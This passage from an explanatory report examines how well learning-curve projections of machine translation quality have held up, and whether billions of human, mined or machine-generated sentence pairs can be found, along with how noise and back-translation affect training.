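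The rough estimate for Google's data in the previous section was 1.4 points per doubling, which would put the score at 1 billion pairs at 38.6 instead of 32. With that score, the ceilings in the last five rows all drop to between 41 and 46, and none of the curves reaches 80. Human translators score no more than about 45 against a single independent reference, so a ceiling in this range doesn't necessarily mean that the translations have stopped improving.

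## How well have projections from learning curves held up?

Projections have held up well when researchers extended a measured curve by a factor of about ten, kept the system and the kind of text the same, and predicted the score. Estimating how much data is needed to reach a target score, as Blin does, is much less reliable. Learning curves are nearly flat where the corpora are large, so an error of two or three points in the score can make the estimated data requirement several times too high or too low.

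### Predicting BLEU from a small corpus

In *Prediction of Learning Curves in Machine Translation* (2012), Kolachina, Cancedda and colleagues set out to help companies budget for training data. A company can pay for 10,000 translated sentences, train small systems on them, and use the scores to decide whether a corpus of 75,000 or 500,000 sentences would be worth the money.

To test this, they trained phrase-based systems on 30 combinations of language pair and subject, including parliamentary debates, medical documents and news. They used fourteen corpus sizes for each combination and several test sets, which gave 96 learning curves. They considered only formulas that always rise, rise more slowly as the corpus grows, and have a ceiling. These conditions exclude both Blin's straight line and logarithmic growth.

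Kolachina and colleagues fitted each of the six remaining formulas to the smaller corpora and compared its predictions with the scores achieved with larger ones. In the table, D is the number of sentence pairs, c is the ceiling, and the errors are in BLEU points.

| Formula for BLEU | Error on the fitted points | Error at the next size | Error at the largest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| c − e^(−aD + b) | 0.63 | 0.94 | 6.94 |
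| c − e^(−aD^α + b) | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| c − e^((D − b)^α) | 0.40 | 0.49 | 1.45 |
| c − aD^(−α) | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| c − (−aD + b)^(−α) | 0.26 | 0.42 | 1.02 |
| c − a/log D | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.46 |

A formula can fit the known scores well and still predict poorly. The first formula comes within about 0.6 points of the scores used to fit it and within a point of the next one, but it misses the score for the largest corpus by almost 7 points. Kolachina and colleagues chose the fourth formula, the power law with a ceiling. The second did slightly better at the largest size, but it has four constants to fit instead of three.

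They then tried the budgeting problem. The "curve alone" columns show the typical error when they extended a curve from a few small corpora. The "combined" columns show the typical error when they also used properties of the text, such as how varied its vocabulary is and how much the two languages differ in word order.

| Corpora used for the fit | 75,000 pairs, curve alone | 75,000 pairs, combined | 500,000 pairs, curve alone | 500,000 pairs, combined |
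|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

When no sentence pairs were available for training, predicting the score at 75,000 pairs from the text properties alone gave an error of about 6 points, compared with 12 for guessing the average score of all the other systems.

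The last row of the table requires no more translation than the row above it, because the 1,000 pairs can come from the 20,000 the company has already paid for. Yet the extra point nearly halves the error of the curve alone. Blin had only two points, too few to fit any formula with a ceiling and three constants.

These errors partly reflect favourable test conditions. Kolachina and colleagues measured them against a smooth curve through all the scores, because retuning a system can alone move BLEU by about a point. But that curve was also a power law with a ceiling, so the test favoured the formula they had chosen. The small and large corpora were also random samples of the same text, so a company that extends its corpus with a different kind of text can't expect the same accuracy.

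Most importantly for Blin's question, the extended curves tended to overestimate scores for large corpora, so data requirements estimated from them would usually have been too low. The straight line through Koehn and Knowles's neural scores erred in the same direction, by a much wider margin.

The resulting error in the data estimate depends on the slope of the learning curve. If each doubling of the data adds g points and the predicted score is e points too high, the true requirement is 2^(e/g) times the estimate. Turchi and colleagues measured 1.5 points per doubling for French-English systems on familiar text. At that slope, the true requirement is 2.4 times the estimate if the predicted score is 1.9 points too high, and seven times the estimate if it is 4.2 points too high.

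### When BLEU stops following the loss

For neural systems, loss is often easier to predict than BLEU. Gordon and colleagues' exponents, for example, barely changed when they used only a few per cent of the data. But predicting loss is useful for planning only if lower loss reliably means better translations.

The models that Isik and colleagues trained on ordinary text before sentence pairs provide a test of this. When the ordinary text included both languages, BLEU followed the formula

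BLEU = (log(A × D^α))^β

where D is the amount of ordinary text and A, α and β are fitted constants. They fitted the formula to the four smallest amounts of text and checked it against the larger ones.

For translation from English into French, the formula worked at first and then failed when the ordinary text was all English, all German or all Romanian, although the loss continued to improve. Someone who monitored only the loss would have kept buying text that lowered the BLEU score. The brevity penalty stayed at 1 throughout, so the score fell because the translations shared fewer word sequences with the reference, not because they were too short. COMET, the learned metric, showed the same pattern.

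It is hard to predict when the formula will fail. Isik and colleagues proposed an alignment score based on how much of the text is in the source language and how much is in the target language. An even mixture of the two scores 1, text entirely in the source language scores 0.7, and text in neither scores 0. English text therefore scores 0.7 for translation from English into both French and German, but the formula failed only for French. French or Romanian text scores 0 for translation from English into German, yet the formula held.

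They recommend saving the model at intervals during the first stage of training, training each saved version on the sentence pairs, and plotting BLEU. If the formula doesn't fit, the text is probably unsuitable. This check detects a failure that has already begun, but a forecaster who has only the early points can't use it to predict a later one.

The failures occurred when the second stage used 42 million or 210 million tokens of translated text, not the full 21 billion. Blin's systems had more sentence pairs than those two smaller datasets, so this problem probably doesn't affect his estimate. But he also assumes that a measured relationship continues beyond the range of the measurements, and in some of these experiments such a relationship did not continue.

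### Typical errors at ten times the scale

Researchers have tested forecasts of this kind more widely for general language models. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) covers models of 36 sizes, from 11 families, whose training computation spans five orders of magnitude. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to only the smaller models' results and compared its predictions with the larger models' results.

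On two large collections of test questions, predictions for ten times as much computation were wrong by 6 percentage points on average, and the error grew as predictions extended further. Individual tasks were harder to predict. The error was below 10% for more than half of them but much larger for some. The method also worked only with models that were already making some progress, because results from poor models gave little indication of how steep the curve would become.

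Averages over many tasks are more predictable than scores on single tasks because sudden jumps on single tasks partly cancel out. BLEU is also an average, over thousands of sentences, which may be one reason its curves are usually smooth. But all the sentences belong to one task, translation, so the error for a single benchmark task is probably the better guide to the error in a BLEU projection.

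Epoch AI also worked backward from a target score to the computation needed to reach it. For BIG-Bench, a collection of varied language tasks, it took 80% as the human level and estimated that models would pass it at about 6 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. To be about 90% sure, it had to allow 5 × 10^26, or about eight times as many. That margin is wide even though BIG-Bench was one of the more predictable cases, with a curve based on dozens of models tested on the same questions.

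Blin's extrapolation to 7 billion is short in data, only 3.5 times his larger corpus, but very long in score, at double the highest he had. In a back-test, the researcher predicts the score for a known larger corpus or model, and that score is usually not far above those already measured. A small error on the data axis is therefore little evidence of whether a system could ever score 80.

### A projection that came close to Blin's

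Two years before Blin, a group at Baidu, the Chinese internet company, published a projection for translation that gives a similar number. In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019) set out to tell hardware designers what future training would require. For five tasks, they chose a target error rate and used the power laws that Hestness and others had measured in 2017 to calculate how much data it would take to reach it.

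For translation, the network got 28% of the reference tokens wrong, and the target was 12%. Since the error is proportional to D^(−0.128), the data has to grow by a factor of

(28/12)^(1/0.128) ≈ 750.

The corpus had 130 million tokens, so the requirement comes to 97.4 billion. The 2017 experiments used 4.5 million sentence pairs, which averaged about 29 tokens each. At that length, the requirement is about 3.4 billion pairs.

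The estimate of 3.4 billion pairs is within a factor of about two of Blin's 7 billion, but the two estimates do not support each other. They have different targets, and nobody knows what BLEU score corresponds to an error rate of 12%. Their curves also disagree. On Blin's line, a system with 3.4 billion pairs would score only 51, far below his professional standard.

The Baidu figure could also easily have come out much higher or lower. Hestness and colleagues consulted experts and earlier studies to choose their targets, but the target for translation is the only one of the five for which they cite no study. The calculation raises the ratio of the two error rates to the power of 7.8, so small changes have large effects:

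| Assumption | Growth in data | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 750 times | 3.4 billion |
| Target of 15% | 131 times | 0.6 billion |
| Target of 10% | 3,100 times | 14 billion |
| Exponent of 0.148 | 306 times | 1.4 billion |
| Exponent of 0.108 | 2,550 times | 11.5 billion |
| Floor of 5% | 2,070 times | 9.3 billion |
| Floor of 10% | 62,000 times | 280 billion |
| Floor of 12% or more | – | never |

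The exponents in the table differ from the published one by 0.02, the amount by which Bansal and colleagues estimated that chance could shift an exponent in their experiments. In the rows with a floor, the curve still passes through 28% at 130 million tokens with the same slope, but levels off at the floor instead of falling towards zero.

The error floor is the most serious problem. A network reaches 12% error only if its first choice matches the reference translator's for 88% of tokens, even where other wordings are just as good. Hestness and colleagues expected translation to have a floor, but their projection assumes that the error can fall to 12% without reaching it.

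They did account for the size of the network, which Blin left out. A corpus 750 times as large would need a network about 90 times as large, with 18.9 billion parameters. They calculated that a single pass through the data would take 16,000 days, or about 44 years, on the most powerful processor then available. Developers could divide the work among many processors, but the projection still requires a great deal of computation as well as more sentence pairs.

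Ghorbani and colleagues used 2.2 billion English-German pairs, fairly close to the projected amount of data, but their results are not enough to tell whether the projection was right. They used transformers, while the Baidu curve came from an older type of network, and they reported loss instead of the error rate. Their networks were also far smaller than the projected 18.9 billion parameters. Still, the floor they found is a reason to doubt any projection based on a pure power law.

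### Speech recognition, from 2003

There has been more time to test an older projection. In *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Moore (2003) estimated how many hours of recorded speech a system would need to recognise words as well as a person. Blin later modelled his count of a translator's sentences on this work.

Lamel and colleagues trained speech recognition systems on up to 140 hours of speech. Moore plotted the percentage of words these systems got wrong against the logarithm of the training hours. The points lay close to straight lines, so he extended the lines until they reached zero errors. This happened at 3 to 10 million hours for one set of experiments and at 600,000 to 800,000 hours for another.

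He estimated that a ten-year-old has heard about 10,000 hours of speech and an 80-year-old about 150,000. The projected amounts therefore equal 4 to 70 lifetimes of listening. A system trained on only the ten-year-old's 10,000 hours would still get 10 to 20% of words wrong.

The lines were less straight than Moore's description suggests. These are the results for systems trained on speech with human transcripts:

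| Hours of speech | Words wrong | Fall per doubling since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 53.1% | – |
| 1 | 33.3% | 8.5 points |
| 33 | 20.7% | 2.5 points |
| 67 | 19.1% | 1.6 points |
| 123 | 18.0% | 1.3 points |

If the error kept falling at the average rate of the last two rows, it would reach zero at about 790,000 hours, which agrees with Moore's range. But the gains had been shrinking all along, so the real requirement should be higher. People make mistakes too, so matching them doesn't require zero error. Moore cites a comparison in which machines made about ten times as many errors as human listeners, which would put the target at a tenth of 18%, or 1.8%. The same line reaches that at about 330,000 hours.

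A later system provides a rough check on Moore's projection. The speech corpus in Hestness and colleagues' 2019 projections had 425 million characters of transcript. At 120 words a minute and six characters a word, that is about 10,000 hours, which matches Moore's figure for a ten-year-old. The system got 9.5% of characters wrong. Its word error rate was probably higher, since one wrong character makes a whole word wrong, so the result is compatible with the 10 to 20% Moore projected. This is weak evidence because the test recordings were different, but his projection seems reasonable at about 70 times the data he had.

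Moore's largest amounts no longer seem unrealistic either. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recogniser it released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of recordings in many languages. That amount is within Moore's lower range, yet Whisper still gets words wrong. The prediction of zero errors at that scale was too optimistic, which is unsurprising because extending the same line slightly further gives a negative number of errors, which is impossible.

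Hestness and colleagues used a power law to project that cutting the character error in speech recognition from 9.5% to 4% would take 33 times as much data, or about 320,000 hours at the same speaking rate. But the exponent they printed, 0.291, gives a factor of about 20. The 320,000 hours is close to the 330,000 from Moore's line only by coincidence, and their translation estimate is also close to Blin's only by coincidence.

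Moore concluded that collecting more speech would not be enough and that the field needed methods that improve faster as data is added. Like Blin, he did not intend his totals as targets for data collection. His systems used hidden Markov models, a statistical method that neural networks later replaced.

### Straight lines against time

Forecasters can also plot quality against the date, so they don't need to know the size of anyone's corpus. The best-known example comes from Translated, a translation company in Rome. Its professional translators correct machine-made drafts in an editing program that records how long they take. The "time to edit" is that time divided by the number of words in the source.

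In January 2023, TNW's *AI translation firm unveils ‘world-first’ timeline to singularity* (2023) reported that the time professionals need to check and correct machine translations had fallen from about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to 2 seconds. At that rate, it would reach 1 second around 2028. The company says a top professional needs one second per word to check a colleague's translation that requires no changes. It calls matching that time with machine output "singularity", a word others use for machines becoming more intelligent than humans.

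This measure has advantages over BLEU. It needs no reference translation, it comes from people doing their normal work, and its target has a practical meaning. It also draws on a large dataset, which Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* describes as more than 2 billion edits by 136,000 translators.

The company did, however, select which edits to count. It kept only six European languages with plenty of data, and it removed sentences that took more than 10 seconds per word or that the translator left unchanged. As machine translation improves, more sentences need no changes and drop out of the average, and those that remain are likely to be harder. The published trend could therefore understate the improvement.

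Translated describes the decline since 2014 as surprisingly linear. But the line cannot continue for long after 2028, because it reaches zero in 2033, and nobody can check a translation in no time. Other curves also pass through the two reported averages:

| Shape of the decline | Seconds per word, start of 2027 | Year it reaches 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of seconds every year | 1.25 | 2028 |
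| Same proportion every year | 1.5 | 2032 |
| Same proportion of the part above 1 second | 1.6 | never |

The third row assumes a minimum of one second, which follows from the company's own definition if even a perfect translation takes that long to check. In 2019, halfway between the two averages, the three curves differ by less than 0.2 seconds. That difference should be measurable with enough edits, so the company's full data may well fit the straight line best up to 2023. But we can't tell from those data whether the line will bend as it approaches the minimum.

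Logrus Global, another translation company, objected to the forecast soon after Translated presented it. Its article *The path to signularity is not linear* argues that each halving of an AI system's errors takes far more resources than the last, so progress must slow down. As evidence, the article compares two translation models after additional training. The larger had 4.7 billion parameters and scored 0.60 on hLEPOR, an automatic score from 0 to 1. The smaller had 7.6 million parameters, according to the article, and scored 0.49.

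That comparison supports diminishing returns to size, but it does not show that progress must slow down over time. Suppose that quality follows logarithmic growth, y = a + b log₂ D, and that the resources D double every T years, so that D = D₀ × 2^(t/T). Then

y = a + b log₂ D₀ + (b/T) × t

which is a straight line in t. Translated gives essentially this explanation. It suggests that every step costs exponentially more than the last, and that the industry's resources have grown exponentially to match. The line would bend if that growth slowed, or if quality approached a limit. Logrus Global is on firmer ground in pointing out that many different curves fit the same data.

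The explanation also shows why we can't answer Blin's question by plotting a line against time. Translated lists three growing resources. Computing power doubles every two years, so it doubled four times between 2015 and 2023. The efficiency of training methods improved 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which is about five and a half doublings in seven years. The number of words that people translate grows by 6.2% a year, so it takes more than 11 years to double. If these figures are right, the editing time fell by more than 40% while the supply of translated text grew by only about 60%. Most of the improvement must then have come from computing power and better methods, so we can't use the trend to estimate how many sentence pairs would have achieved the same result.

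In 2024, Translated brought its forecast forward, saying in *Introducing Lara, a Breakthrough Translation AI System* that it expected a more powerful version of its new system, Lara, to reach singularity in 2025. It planned to invest in computing rather than sentence pairs. According to Translated's *The Power of Languages*, Lara had taken 1.2 million hours of processor time to train, and the company planned to use 20 million in 2025, about 17 times as much, to get closer to its goal.

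Translated also began to chart its progress in a different unit, errors per 1,000 words. Its *A Comprehensive Assessment of Lara's Translation Capabilities* plots errors that reviewers counted in chats, customer reviews and product descriptions. The company reported a rate of 2.4 for Lara. In 2022 it had reported about 50 for typical machine translation and 5 for a translation that two professionals had corrected in turn. Uncorrected machine translation is unlikely to have improved in two years from about 50 errors to 2.4, about half the rate for the professionally corrected translation, so the two sets of counts probably aren't comparable. A chart that combined them would not extend the 2015–2023 line.

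The 2025 date has passed without an announcement of parity. Translated's *Introducing Lara 3* (July 2026) gives no editing time and does not claim that Lara 3 matches top professionals. It reports that Lara 3 came first in blind human evaluations, narrowly ahead of the leading general-purpose models. Translated's product page, *The world’s most reliable AI translator*, says that 82% of Lara's translations were rated accurate by at least two of three professional translators, compared with 80% for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5. These results rank the systems against each other, but without ratings of human translations of the same sentences, they do not show how far any system is from a professional's level.

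The original forecast of 2028 has been neither confirmed nor refuted. Translated's *Localization Efficiency Metrics*, an undated guide for customers, still gives one second as the goal and describes the decline as linear, but it contains no measurement more recent than the 2 seconds of 2023. If the company repeated its measurement now, with the same languages and exclusions, an average of about 1.25 seconds would support a linear decline, and 1.5 seconds or more would suggest the decline has slowed.

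## Can billions of good sentence pairs be found or made?

Blin's straight line assumes that the seventh billion sentence pairs would be as useful as the first, though he expected the later pairs to be worse. Developers can now mine hundreds of millions of pairs from the web for the languages with the most data, and generate billions for dozens of others. How much those pairs count towards the seven billion depends on their flaws.

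### How many pairs exist

English-German is one of the language combinations with the most data. Bansal and colleagues started with the largest public release of ParaCrawl, which is much larger than an earlier version with 223 million pairs. They removed duplicates, very long sentences and text in the wrong language, which left about 750 million pairs. They then discarded pairs that scored below 0.5 on Bicleaner, a program that estimates whether two sentences are translations of each other, leaving about 300 million. Google's private English-German corpus has 2.2 billion pairs, less than a third of the seven-billion estimate.

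OPUS, a large public library of parallel corpora, has 102.9 billion sentence pairs in 1,038 languages, counting each sentence once for every pair of languages it appears in. A line of film dialogue with subtitles in 40 languages therefore counts as 780 pairs, and subtitles make up over a quarter of the total.

The training data for the WMT (2025) competition gives a better idea of how much text one language pair has. English-Russian has the most, at 615.6 million lines, but about 39 million of those are back-translations and another 13.6 million are Wikipedia titles averaging about two words. Some lists also contain the same text twice. The Arabic list included the WikiMatrix collection from two distributors until WMT dropped the second copy in 2026. The 2026 lists otherwise contain largely the same collections, plus some newly mined text for languages such as Czech and Icelandic.

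| Language paired with English | Collection | Sentence pairs | Growth needed to reach 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Google, private | 2.2 billion | 3 times |
| German | ParaCrawl, lightly filtered | 750 million | 9 times |
| Russian | WMT 2025 | 616 million | 11 times |
| German | ParaCrawl, strictly filtered | 300 million | 23 times |
| Icelandic | WMT 2025 | 31 million | 220 times |
| Irish | ParaCrawl, on OPUS | 3.2 million | 2,200 times |
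| Somali | ParaCrawl, on OPUS | 14,900 | 470,000 times |
| Maasai | WMT 2025 | none found | – |

Searching more of the web finds more sentence pairs, but not as many as are needed. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes over 380 million pairs between English and 50 languages. For the project's next release, *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) searched 7.2 petabytes of web archives and extracted about 1.1 billion pairs between English and 28 European languages. That total is less than a sixth of what Blin wanted for a single language. Danish had the most pairs, with over 120 million, and Norwegian Nynorsk the fewest, with about 350,000.

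Paying people to write five billion missing translations would cost $7.5 billion, at 15 words a sentence and the 10 cents a word that Gordon and colleagues assumed. If each translator finished 200 sentences a day, 250 days a year, the work would take 100,000 translators one year. Checking existing translations is cheaper. The organisers of one WMT task in 2026 spent eight months and about 30,000 euros on aligning and verifying a dataset with 140,000 training sentences. At that rate, about 21 euro cents a sentence, five billion sentences would cost a little over a billion euros.

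### What noise does

Developers who can't afford this have to use web text with errors in it. Raw web text had lowered the score of Khayrallah and Koehn's neural system by almost ten BLEU points. To find out why, they inspected the text by hand, sorted its errors into types and made an artificial corpus of each type. They then added each corpus to the clean German-English training data in amounts from 5% to 100% of the clean data's size. The table shows the neural system's BLEU scores. With the clean data alone, it scored 27.2.

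| Added text | 5% | 20% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 27.4 | 24.7 | 17.3 |
| Sentences paired with the wrong translation | 26.5 | 26.3 | 25.3 |
| German words in random order | 26.9 | 26.4 | 25.5 |
| English words in random order | 27.0 | 26.4 | 26.1 |
| French in place of the English | 26.7 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| English on both sides | 27.2 | 26.7 | 26.9 |
| German on both sides | 17.6 | 5.6 | 3.2 |

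Most kinds of noise lowered the system's score by about two points or less, even when half of its training data was faulty. Sentence pairs with German on both sides did far more harm. The network probably learned to copy its input, because a German sentence it should translate looks just like one it should copy. Pairs with English on both sides did little harm, since this system never has to translate English. The phrase-based system was much less sensitive to copies and still scored 21.1 when they made up half of its data.

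Bansal and colleagues tested whether noise changes how quickly the loss falls as a corpus grows. They trained the same network on increasing amounts of three versions of ParaCrawl: the 750 million lightly filtered pairs, the 300 million that passed Bicleaner, and the better half according to a second filter. The second filter scores each pair with two translation models, one of which was trained further on trusted text.

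In a separate experiment, they damaged a clean corpus by replacing 10% of the characters with random ones, deleting 15% of the words and mismatching 10% of the sentences. One version had this noise in the English source text and another had it in the German target text.

Their law for a network of fixed size fitted all these corpora, with an exponent of 0.278 for the three versions of ParaCrawl and 0.296 for the clean and damaged ones. The other constants differed. These are the losses that the fitted formulas give; the two groups of three rows come from different corpora and should not be compared with each other:

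| Training text | 1 million pairs | 16 million | 256 million | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaCrawl, lightly filtered | 2.52 | 1.31 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| ParaCrawl, second filter | 2.27 | 1.23 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| ParaCrawl, Bicleaner | 2.17 | 1.20 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Clean corpus | 2.01 | 1.07 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Noise in the source | 2.27 | 1.21 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Noise in the target | 3.01 | 2.09 | 1.99 | 1.98 |

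Filtering helps a lot with a small corpus and hardly at all with a large one. When data is the main limit and two corpora have the same exponent p but different multipliers a₁ and a₂, the first must be (a₁/a₂)^(1/p) times as large as the second to give the same loss. For ParaCrawl without and with Bicleaner, that ratio is (2.501/2.130)^(1/0.278), so a filtered corpus matches an unfiltered one about 1.8 times as large. But Bicleaner keeps only one pair in 2.5, so a developer who can train on every pair loses nothing by skipping the filter.

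More data cannot make up for the artificial noise in the same way. When the noise is in the target text, the network learns to predict it. If each character has a 10% chance of being wrong, a five-letter word is spelled correctly only 59% of the time (0.9^5). The best possible model of such text gives the correct spelling a probability of 0.59, a loss of 0.53 at that word, no matter how many examples it is trained on. Noise in the source does less damage because the network never has to produce it.

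These results are compatible with the collapse that Khayrallah and Koehn found. Noise can do harm without changing the exponent, as the row for target noise shows. The kind of noise also matters, because copied sentences teach the network a consistent wrong rule and random errors don't. Bansal and colleagues had also already removed text in the wrong language from their "unfiltered" ParaCrawl, which should have caught most German sentences on the English side. A crude filter like this is essential, but stricter ones matter less as the corpus grows.

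If the five billion pairs Blin wants to add are worse than the first two billion by the same factor of 1.8, he would need roughly 9 billion of them, for a total of 11 billion, even if growth were linear. Text from unfamiliar subjects adds less to the score, so it would raise the total further.

### Machine translation on the web

Blin also warned that developers who collect translations from the web may collect their own system's output. Free machine translation has been online since 1997, so a lot of its output has had time to accumulate.

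Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, looked for it in ccMatrix, a collection of 10.9 billion sentence pairs from web pages saved between December 2017 and February 2020. They merged pairs that shared a sentence, so that "hello", "hola" and "olá" became one group in three languages. This left 6.4 billion different sentences in 2.2 billion groups, covering 90 languages. They then used CometQE, a learned metric that needs no reference translation, to score a million translations for each of several language pairs:

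| Languages in the group | Share of sentences | Average quality score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.9% | 74.5 |
| 3–4 | 29.7% | 72.7 |
| 5–7 | 15.7% | 70.4 |
| 8 or more | 11.7% | 68.3 |

Thompson and colleagues found that the more languages a sentence appeared in, the worse its translations were. They conclude that machines produced most of the translations of sentences that appear in many languages. People often translate a text into one other language, but translating it into ten by machine costs almost nothing.

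The first column shows that 57.1% of sentences with at least one translation were in groups of three or more languages. In English, 9.4% of all sentences had a translation, and in French 17.5% did. The 57.1% figure doesn't measure how much of the web machines have translated, because it leaves out sentences with no translation and because people translated some of the texts that exist in many languages, such as laws and scripture.

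The problem is worst for languages with little text. In the ten languages with the fewest sentences, the average sentence appeared in 8.6 languages, compared with 4.0 for the ten with the most. The content is also poor. When linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences by topic, "conversation and opinion" made up 22.5% of those that appeared in two languages and 40.1% of those in eight or more. Most of the sentences sampled from this category came from low-quality articles on subjects such as deciding to be happy or tips for new boat owners. The articles seemed to have been written in English, probably to earn advertising money, and then machine-translated.

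The software that finds sentence pairs makes this worse. LASER, the program behind ccMatrix, converts sentences into lists of numbers and pairs sentences whose lists are close together. Thompson and colleagues found that LASER rated machine translations about 2.8% closer to the source than human ones. It therefore tends to select machine translations, so ccMatrix may contain a larger share of them than the web does.

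If most of these pages were first written in English, they should do more damage to systems that translate from English, which have to learn to produce the machine-translated text. When the translation is into English, that text is only the input and the target is English written by people. Noise in the source does less harm than noise in the target.

More recently, Oepen and colleagues asked fluent speakers of 23 languages to read random documents from their collection of web pages saved up to 2025. The readers marked unnatural text, including keyword lists, boilerplate and very obvious machine translation. With 95% confidence, the share was 5 to 13% for German, 10 to 21% for French, 24 to 30% for Czech and 2 to 5% for Russian. These figures are hard to interpret because one Czech reader marked 34% of the documents and another only 1%. They also cover all text, not just translations, and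 would miss any machine translation good enough to pass as human. The share of undetected machine translation should grow as systems improve, though each such sentence should do less harm.

### Pairs made by back-translation

Developers also add machine translations to their data on purpose, usually through back-translation. For an English-to-German system, a reverse system translates German text written by people into English. This puts the machine's errors on the source side, where they do less harm, but the errors are systematic. For example, "Schloss" can mean a castle or a lock. If the reverse system always chooses "castle", it will never produce a pair that matches "lock" with "Schloss", no matter how many sentences it translates.

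Bansal and colleagues measured the effect of such errors. They kept the German half of their corpus, replaced the English half with translations from four German-to-English systems of different sizes, and trained the same English-to-German network on increasingly large samples of each version. The exponent fell from about 0.27 for human pairs to between 0.19 and 0.20 for back-translated ones. When data is the main limit, halving the loss therefore takes about 13 times as many human pairs, compared with about 34 times as many back-translated pairs.

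The final loss was also higher than with human pairs. With unlimited pairs, the fitted formula gives a loss of 1.34 for the smallest reverse system and 1.16 for the largest, compared with 0.87 for human pairs. The human figure comes from the fits for the same network elsewhere in the paper. The multiplier printed for human pairs in this comparison, 1.196, would give 0.53, but it is probably a misprint because the other fits to this corpus have 1.969. A better reverse system therefore helps, especially with a large corpus, but it did not raise the exponent.

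By the same formulas, a network of about 300 million parameters needs only 10 million human pairs to reach a loss of 1.16, the loss it would reach with an unlimited supply of back-translated pairs. If Blin's seven billion pairs were all back-translations of this quality, they would train such a network no better than 10 million human pairs.

Bansal and colleagues trained on back-translated pairs alone, while the 2018 system that overtook DeepL with the help of back-translation also kept its 5.2 million human pairs. This difference may explain why the results seem to contradict each other. A developer with 5 million human pairs can gain a lot from back-translation, but one with 2 billion probably has much less to gain, at least from reverse systems like these.

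Back-translation also needs enough text in the target language. Oepen and colleagues collected 584 billion tokens of French but only 3.2 billion of Basque. At about 27 tokens a sentence, the average in the corpus of Bansal and colleagues, the French text comes to about 22 billion sentences, three times what Blin's estimate requires, and the Basque text to about 120 million.

### Pairs made by large language models

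Developers can translate English text, which is plentiful, into languages like Basque. Oepen and colleagues did this for 36 languages and varieties, including Basque, Icelandic and Maltese. They used compact translation models because large language models would have been too slow at that scale.

In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) used a large language model, Tower+, alongside compact models to translate 100 billion tokens of English into 36 European languages, producing about 4.8 trillion tokens. At 27 tokens a sentence, the English text yields roughly 3.7 billion pairs for each language, about half of the seven-billion estimate. The shortage is therefore nearly over for these languages in quantity.

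However, a system that translates from English into Basque would have to learn from Basque written by a machine. It can learn to match that machine but has little chance of translating better. If a language model could produce billions of translations of professional quality, it would already have reached Blin's goal without training on them.

FineTranslations, a dataset from the AI company Hugging Face, avoids part of this problem. According to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FineTranslations, a Trillion-Token Multilingual Parallel Text Dataset* (2026), the company used Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to translate web text from more than 500 languages into English. For a system that translates out of English, this is back-translation with a much stronger reverse system than those of 2022. The dataset has over a trillion tokens, or perhaps 18 billion pairs across all languages,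 although some of the original web text is probably machine-translated too.

Some evidence suggests that such data is useful. Language models trained on *MultiSynt/MT* did better with less training data, although the paper notes limitations in the benchmarks. Oepen and colleagues call their first results encouraging but want larger studies of the risks of training on "non-natural" text. Both results mainly concern general language models, so they don't establish whether pairs from a large language model train a translation system as well as human pairs do. The 2022 experiments suggest that a stronger reverse system would lower the final loss without making each doubling of the data more effective. But their largest reverse system was much weaker than today's language models, so the limit of 10 million human pairs is probably too low for text that these models translate.

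## Has translation improved since 2021 by adding sentence pairs?

For languages with plenty of text, translation has improved mainly by means other than adding sentence pairs. The leading systems are now large language models, which learn mostly from monolingual text and can become good translators with a few thousand sentence pairs per language. Blin's estimate assumes that quality depends on the number of pairs, so this change is a bigger problem for it than any error in his slope or target. For languages with little text, a shortage of pairs may still be holding translation back.

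### How a language model learns to translate

A large language model first learns to predict the next token of ordinary text, such as web pages, books and computer code. This training gives it no source sentences to translate, yet if a user later types an English sentence followed by "Spanish:", the model continues with a Spanish translation.

"Bruja", Spanish for "witch", often occurs near the Spanish words for "broom" and "spell", just as "witch" often occurs near the English ones. A network that processes both languages can represent words with similar neighbours by similar numbers, but Spanish text alone doesn't show that "bruja" means "witch", so the network needs some fixed points to line the languages up. Names, numerals and borrowed words can serve as fixed points because they look alike in both languages. Translations that happen to be in the text, such as a bilingual menu or a language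 lesson, are better ones.

*Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023) counted such translations in the training text of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model that Google introduced in 2022. About 1.4% of the training examples contained text in two languages, and 0.34% contained at least one sentence with its translation. These translations came to more than 30 million sentence pairs in at least 44 languages, about 0.4% as many as Blin's seven billion.

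To test whether these pairs mattered, the researchers trained much smaller models with and without the bilingual text. Removing it made the translations substantially worse, but the effect was smaller in larger models. The researchers also used the pairs to see how people lay out translations on the web. Prompts that copied those layouts, for example by naming the target language in that language, improved PaLM's translations out of English.

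So PaLM did not learn to translate from monolingual text alone, and the experiments don't show whether a model of its size could. Languages with more monolingual text also had more translations included by chance, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

### How many pairs does a language model need?

*A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation* (2023) was the first clear test. It trained two open 7-billion-parameter language models, LLaMA-2 and MPT, to translate English into Russian using 10,000, 100,000, 1 million, 5 million and 20 million sentence pairs.

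LLaMA-2's COMET scores peaked after training on 10,000 or 100,000 sentence pairs, then fell. MPT started as the weaker translator but kept improving with more pairs, and at 20 million pairs the two models were about equally good. Training on so many pairs probably overwrote what LLaMA-2 had already learned about Russian from ordinary text.

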